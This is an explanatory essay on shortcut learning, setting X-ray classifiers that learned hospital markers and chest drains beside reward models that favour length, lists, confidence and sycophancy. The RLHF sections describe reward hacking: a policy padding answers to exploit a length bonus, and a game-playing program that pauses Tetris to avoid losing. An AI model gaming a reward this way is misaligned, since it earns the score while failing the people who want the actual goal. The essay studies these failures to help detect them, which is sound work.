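# What radiology's shortcut failures teach about hidden heuristics in reward models

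## What is a shortcut, and what do an X-ray classifier and a reward model share?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the model relies on, even though the model's builders want it to judge something else. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so an image classifier can find cows quite well by finding grass, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

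Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from chest X-ray classifiers, which estimate from an image whether a patient has a disease. Some of these classifiers relied on the hospital's marker on the film, or on a tube that a doctor had inserted as treatment. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have a fault that looks similar. They can score a long, neatly formatted or confident answer above a better one. Researchers have spent years working out how the X-ray failures happen and how to catch them. How much of that work applies to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of model are.

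### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) states the idea in general form and illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but guessed at random when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule a person would pick, because at least three rules fitted the training images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller).

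Ordinary overfitting is a different failure from learning a shortcut, and it is easier to catch. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same source. Developers guard against this by setting aside some data at random before training and testing the model on it afterwards. A model that relies on a shortcut still scores well on this test, because the data set aside contain the same correlation between cows and grass, or between moons and corners. The fault shows only on data where the correlation no longer holds. This is why medical researchers stress the difference between an internal test, on unseen cases from the sources used in training, and an external test, on cases from some other source.

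Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many systematic correlations. They say networks learn these correlations so readily partly because cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple feature that is sufficient for the task.

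Definitions of a shortcut vary a little. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) defines shortcuts as correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. Geirhos and colleagues stress the failure to generalise, and concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nobody would dispute the intended solution for stars and moons, but people do dispute it for written answers, where extra length sometimes carries extra information.

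### From radiology reports to a classifier

CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford, is a fairly typical example of the data used to train X-ray classifiers. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) gathered 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients. Labelling so many by hand would have cost far too much, so they took the labels from radiologists' existing reports. A rule-based program searched the summary section of each report for mentions of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. "No evidence of pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) should give a negative label, and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) an uncertain one.

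The network took in each image at 320 by 320 pixels and output a probability for each observation. During training it processed 16 images at a time, and after each batch an algorithm adjusted its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a case labelled positive, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the network's probability for the finding; for a case labelled negative, it is −log(1 − *p*). A confident wrong output therefore produces a large loss. But the network receives only images and their labels, and nothing in the procedure indicates which part of an image a label refers to.

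Researchers usually report the performance of such a classifier as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the classifier gives two patients with pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores from the patients without pneumonia, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.6. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether the 0.9 came from a shadow in the lung or from a metal token in the corner of the film.

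### From preference pairs to a reward model

A reward model learns from preference pairs. To create a pair, developers obtain two answers to the same prompt and record which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a human annotator or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small addition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common design in which this addition is a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (tokens are word fragments) into a single number, the score *r*.

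The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to preferences. It gives each answer a strength of $e^{r}$ and lets each answer win in proportion to its strength:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)).$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training lowers the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

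The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The textbook therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it orders held-out pairs, by its calibration and by what happens when developers use it. The share of held-out pairs that a reward model orders correctly is similar to AUC, although the two answers in a preference pair always share a prompt. Both figures measure how often a model scores the better item of a pair higher, but not why it does so.

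Reward models do most of their work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions.
2. They collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

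Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without any further training. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, they also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, along with human preferences that are hard to quantify. Surface features (length, lists, bold type, tone) are therefore hard to classify as shortcuts, since they are sometimes part of what the reward model is supposed to judge.

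Suppose a reward model uses length as a shortcut, so that its score equals an answer's true quality plus 0.5 for every 100 tokens. Answer A has quality 2 and is 100 tokens long, so it scores 2.5. Answer B has quality 1.5 and is 300 tokens long, so it scores 3.0. The model therefore gives B, the worse answer, a probability of σ(0.5), about 0.62, of being preferred. On quality alone, A would have had that probability. Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring answer, so given these two it returns B every time. During training, a policy can gain half a point of reward either by improving the answer's quality by that much or by adding 100 tokens of padding.

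### What the two systems share

Both systems learn from labels that stand in for something else. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured the gap for X-rays by comparing two sets of labels for the same 500 studies, one from radiologists who looked at the images and one from a radiologist who read only the report summaries. Agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. Not all of the disagreement was error, because a radiologist who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" is comparing today's image with an earlier one, and a colleague who sees only today's image may find no edema.

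The automatic labelling program also makes mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two large datasets and agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. For pneumonia, they agreed with between 15% and 45%. The sample held equal numbers from six categories, which gave rare, difficult findings extra weight, so these figures are not error rates for the datasets as a whole. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, at least one of them disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases, which points to the program as the source of much of the error.

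Preference labels are weak in a different way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The second problem is more likely to create a shortcut, because random disagreement mostly makes what a model learns less precise, while a reward model will learn a consistent preference for confident wording.

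Both kinds of training data also contain features that correlate with the labels. In CheXpert, 56.4% of the training studies carry a positive label for support devices, a category that covers tubes, pacemakers and other equipment, and very ill patients tend to have more of it. X-rays also carry traces of the hospital they came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public datasets an X-ray came from, and it reached an F1 score of 0.993, where 1 is the maximum. In preference data, the equivalent of the hospital marker can be a bulleted list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training pairs for a widely used family of reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Perhaps the listed answers were also better organised or more complete. The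 labels don't record why annotators chose an answer, so a bonus for lists fits them either way.

Internal tests therefore make both systems look better than they are. One of Rafferty and Rajan's classifiers, trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health, reached an average AUC of 0.921 on unseen images from the same source but 0.516 on images from Stanford, barely better than guessing. Such a drop does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut, since patients, equipment and labelling methods also differ between datasets. Performance does not always drop, either. One classifier trained on the Stanford images did better on a Spanish dataset (0.880) than on Stanford's own images (0.816). In the best-known case where researchers did trace the drop to a shortcut, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

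For reward models, high scores on a standard benchmark are similarly weak evidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user for its own sake).

### Where they differ

The label on an X-ray can be checked against evidence outside the image. A CT scan can usually settle whether a lung has collapsed, and pneumonia, as Irvin and colleagues note, is a clinical diagnosis, so doctors also rely on symptoms and laboratory tests. A researcher who distrusts the labels can therefore get better ones, at some expense. Preference labels often have no such independent check. If an annotator prefers the longer of two decent answers to a question about sleep, the only further evidence is what other people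 prefer.

Reward models can sometimes be checked against an outside standard too, because some answers are either right or wrong. Fein and colleagues used this to test for length bias on school mathematics problems, where they could pad a correct answer and it would still be correct. But much of what developers want from a reward model concerns tone, thoroughness and judgment, which have no such standard.

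The other difference is that only the reward model has something optimised against it. An X-ray classifier reads images that were taken for other reasons, not to earn a high score. In RLHF, the algorithm repeatedly searches for answers that score well, by whatever route is easiest. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to play Tetris but paused the game to avoid losing. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises the reward that the designers wrote down while performance on what they wanted gets worse.

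In the worked example, the length bonus would do little harm if all answers were about the same length. But a policy that has drifted to 1,000 tokens per answer gets five points from the bonus alone, more than either A or B scores for quality. A test set fixed before training may contain no answers that long, so some of a reward model's failures appear only after optimisation.

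## How did a pneumonia detector learn to recognise the hospital?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set out to test whether a pneumonia detector would work outside the hospital that supplied its training images. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where the labels marked it in 34.2% of images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

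The team reproduced CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector, and trained it on three sets of images: NIH's, Mount Sinai's and the two combined. They kept a fifth of the patients at each hospital for internal tests. None of the three pneumonia models trained on the Indiana images, which served as their external test. The AUCs were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
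|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons between an internal and an external test, the external score was significantly lower. The NIH model did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model did worse at NIH, and the jointly trained model fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital models showed no significant drop in Indiana, but this is only weakly reassuring because the Indiana images include just 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a fall of ten points or a rise of five.

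Merging the test sets from Mount Sinai and NIH made the model look much better than it was on either. It scored 0.931 on the merged set, which is the strangest result in the table, because on the same images it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 for NIH's.

### What the hospital alone is worth

Merging two hospitals' test images adds pairs to the AUC calculation in which the sick patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so the sick patient in these pairs nearly always comes from there. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore rank nearly all of these pairs correctly without using the lungs.

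Zech and colleagues tested how well a patient's hospital alone could predict pneumonia. They ignored the image and gave every patient a score equal to the average pneumonia rate at that patient's hospital. On the pooled test set, these scores had an AUC of 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network achieved on patients from its own hospital. This baseline takes minutes to compute, yet even a team looking for this kind of problem added it only after outside review of their analysis.

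The figure is easy to reproduce by hand. The pooled test set has 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. If pneumonia is as common in the test images as in the full datasets, Mount Sinai contributes about 2,869 positive cases and NIH about 265, so 91.6% of the positives come from Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai also contributes about 5,519 negatives and NIH about 21,797, so only 20.2% of the negatives come from Mount Sinai. When one positive and one negative are drawn at random, ranking them by hospital is right if the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, their scores tie, which counts as half. In the rare case that the positive is from NIH and the negative is from Mount Sinai, the ranking is wrong and counts as zero.

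$$\text{AUC} \approx \underbrace{0.916 \times 0.798}_{\text{right order}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\underbrace{0.916 \times 0.202 + 0.084 \times 0.798}_{\text{ties}}\big) \approx 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857$$

The published value is slightly higher mainly because pneumonia was a little more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the full set. Its rate in the test images was roughly 35.8%, judging by the accuracy figures for that test.

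The same arithmetic also shows where the 0.931 came from. In about a quarter of the pairs in the pooled test, both patients come from the same hospital, and on those the jointly trained model did about as well as the models trained on one hospital. To reach 0.931, it must have ranked the sick patient higher in at least about 98% of the pairs that compare a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, versus about 90% for the model trained only at Mount Sinai. So nearly all of the gain on the pooled test, from 0.862 to 0.931, came from pairs that can be ranked correctly by hospital alone.

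Patients from Mount Sinai were more likely to have a pneumonia label, so the hospital was real information. But it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, because it is the same for all of them. The damage is clearer when the model's scores are used to flag patients. For each test set, the team chose a threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the jointly trained model wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

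Even a model that meets the 95% sensitivity target could miss more than half of NIH's pneumonia cases. The target allows about 160 missed cases in the pooled test, and NIH had only about 265 cases in total.

### Changing the disease rates on purpose

The drop in Indiana, like any drop on external data, could have causes other than a shortcut. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which technicians take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling methods also differed. People labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, and a rule-based program labelled the NIH images. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that the team had trained on 405 hand-labelled reports, and it counted a report as positive if the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility.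 The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), reports that this program correctly classified 34 of 41 positive reports and 74 of 81 negative ones in a test.

Differences in labelling therefore account for some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) presents evidence that the relation between an image and its label varies across public X-ray datasets. This variation alone could make a model less accurate at a new hospital, even if it used only the lungs.

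In the first table, the jointly trained model's 0.815 was the best of the three scores in Indiana, though the intervals overlap. Training on both hospitals therefore did no visible harm there. But it raised the internal score by more than the external one, so anyone who saw only the internal score would have overestimated how well the model would perform in Indiana.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, the team built five new training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates for men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. At one extreme, 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, and at the other, these rates were reversed. The team trained a network on each set, then tested it on unseen patients sampled in the same proportions and on the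 unchanged Indiana images. The table's column for the hospital alone comes from applying the pair calculation above to these rates.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
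| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same (P = 0.88). As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose from 0.739 to 0.899 while the Indiana score fell from 0.732 to 0.641. The scores also diverged, but less steeply, when NIH had the higher rate.

This is much stronger evidence than the original drop, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept everything else as constant as they could. The hospitals, labelling programs, network design, number of training images and Indiana test stayed the same, so a difference in labelling between Indiana and the other two sites can't explain why the gap appears in four rows and vanishes in the fifth. The size of the effect also follows the size of the cause, in both directions. The design needs only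 a feature that researchers can record and a dataset large enough to resample, so it would work just as well for answer length in preference data.

The evidence for the internal gain is stronger than the evidence for the external drop. All four skewed sets gave significantly higher internal scores than the balanced one. The team didn't test whether the fall in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 was significant, and with 39 cases the two confidence intervals overlap. Skewing the rates also meant that, in the top row, 99% of the positive training cases came from Mount Sinai, so the network learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from one hospital's patients and one program's labels. That could lower the Indiana score somewhat even in a network that ignored the hospital.

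### How the team found the cues

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%).

They then made heatmaps of this network's output, which divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and showed how strongly each square indicated a particular hospital. The corners stood out, and on individual images the brightest spot was often a small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The token's appearance varied between hospitals.

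Cropping out the token and retraining would have achieved little. On 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 heatmap squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares. The team suggested that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images leave traces almost everywhere. The team conceded that heatmaps are inexact. Each square also draws on an area wider than itself, so some squares near the edge may have picked up the token from a neighbouring square.

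A later experiment removes that doubt by using patches too small to show a token. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, cut a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray, enlarged it and trained a network only on that. The network identified which of four public datasets an image came from 73% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

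A detector trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem on a smaller scale. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, and made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a detector could use the department as a cue. The researchers learned why the two groups were so easy to separate only when they later looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images had a different style of text and were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

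These classifiers show that the information is available in the image, which is easily confused with showing that a pneumonia detector uses it. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could read the scanning site from the internal activations of networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of brain scans. It could, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the classifier did just as well with an untrained copy of the network, which had random weights, and with the scan itself, shrunk to a block of 12 by 12 by 12 values and not passed through any network. The site information was already in the data, so finding it in a network's activations doesn't show what training taught the network to do with it.

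The evidence that the pneumonia detector used hospital cues comes from the engineered disease rates. Heatmaps of the detector add some support, though it is more anecdotal. A member of the team published several in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* One shows an X-ray with signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The model correctly ranked this patient in the top 3% for risk, but the largest contributions came from the bottom edge of the image, and two of the most suspicious parts of the lung counted against pneumonia. When detecting enlarged hearts, the model did rely on the heart, but it also adjusted its estimate according to markers around the edge. The post suggests that a model relies more on such markers when the disease is difficult to see.

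### More hospitals, and evening out the rates

The original study pooled a single pair of hospitals. Compton and colleagues tried every pairing of four public datasets with nine labels, 108 comparisons in total, to test whether adding a second hospital's images to the training data helped. They calculated accuracy separately for the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and used the lowest of the four figures as their main measure instead of pooled AUC. In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered this figure, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

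They could also check which patients the model diagnosed less accurately. Suppose hospital A has more disease than hospital B. A model that labels everyone at A sick and everyone at B healthy will be right only about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones. If a real model is moving towards this rule, its accuracy should rise for those two groups and fall for A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. A model that had simply become better at reading lungs should not get worse for any group. The changes matched the shortcut's pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons.

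Results for pneumonia were among those that worsened most, while results for enlarged hearts nearly always improved. This agrees with the heatmaps, and both findings may arise because an enlarged heart is easier to detect than pneumonia. It also means that the pneumonia study, though influential, covered a disease especially prone to this failure.

Equal disease rates had closed the gap in the engineered experiment, which suggests discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. Compton and colleagues found that this balancing usually helps but isn't reliable. Of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved results in 45, but only 33 of those beat training on one hospital alone. Of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it throws away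 data.

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues trained classifiers on images whose pixels they had shuffled at random, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. On shuffled chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the average AUC over five findings was still 0.63, and on a mixture of Boston and NIH images it was 0.68. When they tested these classifiers on shuffled images from other hospitals, the scores dropped to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, so the classifiers had learned something specific to the hospitals they were trained on.

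With unshuffled images, the Boston model and the mixed model both scored 0.85 internally. On images from Stanford, the Boston model scored 0.73 and the mixed model 0.69, a difference that could not be predicted from their internal scores. The mixed training set was less than half the size of the Boston one, which may account for some of the difference.

Newer models still contain the signal. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 public image models that developers reuse as a starting point for diagnostic tools. From the models' internal features, a simple classifier could identify the maker of the X-ray machine, out of 15, for 85.7% of images. Always guessing the most common maker would have been right for 31.9%. Identifying the institution, out of 37, was harder. The classifier was right for 46.6%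 of images, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution. The near-perfect recognition in 2018 may be partly due to the small number of very different hospitals involved. By Rahbar's argument, these figures show that a tool built on the models could learn to use information about the machine or the hospital, not that any tool relies on it.

Testing a model at a new hospital can catch this shortcut, but it can miss cues that accompany a disease from one hospital to the next. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a model that raises its estimate whenever it finds the word PORTABLE on the film may still do well at a new hospital. It will be of little use to a doctor who ordered the portable X-ray and wants to know what is in the lungs. Zech and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 and gave a second example, the drain that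 doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

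## Why did collapsed-lung detectors rely on the chest drain?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Without treatment, the worst cases end in respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse, according to the review *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors may only need to watch a small pneumothorax. For a larger one, they often insert a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is visible on an X-ray for as long as it stays in.

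Hospitals want automatic detectors largely because X-rays wait in a queue to be read. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, built one that could move urgent images to the front. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that reports on X-rays showing a pneumothorax took an hour and a half on average at a Munich hospital, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. Faster reading most helps patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and these patients have no drain. A detector that relies on drains will instead prioritize patients whose doctors have already diagnosed the pneumothorax and started treatment.

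### What a radiologist noticed in the errors

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a reproduction of CheXNet that Zech had supplied. It was trained on the NIH images and had a respectable overall score. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that a large share of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist on the team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain" so that the team could score the two groups separately.

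The detector's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the patients without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the drained cases and 15% of the undrained ones. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced these results using drain labels from an automatic detector.

The team reported that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, but the share among the cases used to calculate the AUCs may have been lower. If both groups were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size, and an overall AUC of 0.87 implies that about 59% had drains. Either way, most of the cases had already been treated, so the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the detector did on patients who no longer needed it.

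Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. One label covers several kinds of case, the dataset does not record which is which, and the model does much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests. A shortcut is only one possible cause. A model may also do badly on a subgroup that is rare, has less accurate training labels, or has subtle visible signs. Subtle signs, rather than the shortcut, could explain part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, since small untreated pneumothoraces are faint enough that radiologists often miss them too.

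### Three ways to look for a hidden subgroup

The most direct method is to list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. They tried it on a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those labelled subtle. However, the list includes only the subgroups that the people making it thought of. Labelling every subgroup can also take too much time, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. The NIH dataset had labels for 14 findings, but not for chest drains.

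Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes instead, and it revealed the drain problem. It needs no list, but the auditor must be able to recognise a pattern by eye. A radiologist who sees a run of missed cases without drains knows why the absence matters. Even a good auditor may overlook a dangerous subgroup that appears only two or three times among the errors.

The third method, algorithmic measurement, uses a program for the first search. The team grouped all test images with the same label by applying k-means clustering to the network's internal features, using between two and five clusters. For each number of clusters, the program found the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. It then returned the pair whose clusters were furthest apart in the feature space. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with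 84% in the low-error cluster, so anyone comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

The same procedure failed on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. The classifier was much better at detecting metal implants (AUC 0.98) than degenerative joint disease (0.76), yet the two clusters contained almost equal shares of implants (29% and 26%) and of joint disease (12% and 8%). Clustering finds a subgroup only if the network's features separate it from the rest. A person must also look at the clusters and work out what distinguishes them. The chest-drain experiment did not really test that step because the team already knew about the drains.

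*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used a later tool of this type to investigate why pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women. The search for poorly handled groups of images pointed to chest drains. The model gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, and differences in drains seemed to account for most of the gap between the sexes.

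### A cue that every hospital has

Testing a model at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on chest drains, because drains look much the same everywhere and doctors insert them for the same reason.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at the Munich hospital. Of the patients with a pneumothorax, 73.3% had a tube in the chest, compared with 13.1% of those without. These shares are enough to calculate what the tube alone is worth, in the same way as for the hospital in the pneumonia study. A rule that gives every patient with a tube a score of 1 and everyone else 0 has an AUC of

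$$0.733 \times 0.869 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.733 \times 0.131 + 0.267 \times 0.869) \approx 0.80.$$

CheXNet scored between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, down from the 0.889 its developers had reported. But very ill patients are harder to X-ray well, and a reader of the overall figures could easily have blamed the drop on that.

Rudolph and colleagues then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. CheXNet's AUC was 0.59 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.55 for the largest, roughly what guessing would give. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original gap. If CheXNet had missed undrained cases only because they were small, it should have done well on the large ones.

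CheXNet had still learned something about lungs. It scored 0.719 on upright X-rays from the emergency department, where no patient had a tube. On the same images, the pooled readings of junior radiologists scored 0.964, and junior doctors from other specialties scored 0.837.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of moving to a new hospital more clearly. CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, had no separate label for chest drains, so two data science students taught themselves to recognise drains and labelled images until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. The team trained detectors on up to 24,000 Stanford images and tested them on Stanford and NIH images. Each test used 300 pneumothorax cases and 300 patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. With the largest training set, the AUCs were as follows.

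| Pneumothorax cases in the test | Stanford images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with, half without | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All without a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

When the detector was tested at NIH, its score fell by about four points for drained patients and eleven for undrained ones, so the drain carried over to the new hospital better than the signs of the disease did. An external test made up mostly of treated patients would have looked reassuring, even though the detector had lost much of its already modest ability to find untreated ones.

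### A commercial system that passed

Seah, Tang and colleagues responded to the drain result in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021) by testing Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled the 2,557 test studies, with access to each patient's earlier and later images, reports and any CT scans. The system's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side.

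Among patients without a drain, the AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.986. The interval for the change from the full test set ran from −0.002 to +0.011, so any loss was smaller than the 0.05 margin the team had set for a clinically significant difference, and performance without drains was non-inferior. The no-drain group contained only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax, but the interval rules out anything close to the ten-point drop that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found.

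The choice of comparison patients is a bigger limitation. To form the no-drain group, the team removed everyone with a drain, including about 180 patients who had a drain but no simple pneumothorax. A model that relied on drains would wrongly flag these patients. Comparing them with the 65 undrained cases would have repeated the test that CheXNet failed in Munich. The overall AUC includes these comparisons, but they make up only 3% of its pairs, so the system could be close to guessing on them and still produce the published figures. That is unlikely for a system this accurate, but the study doesn't rule it out.

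The test images also came from the same population as the training images, though from different patients. An outside evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, offers some reassurance. It tested the same version of the system on 1,404 trauma patients, with CT reports as the standard, and found it better than radiologists at identifying pneumothorax. The comparison was with radiologists, so it provides little evidence about drains specifically.

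The vendor funded the reply, and nine of its eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, had no interests to declare.

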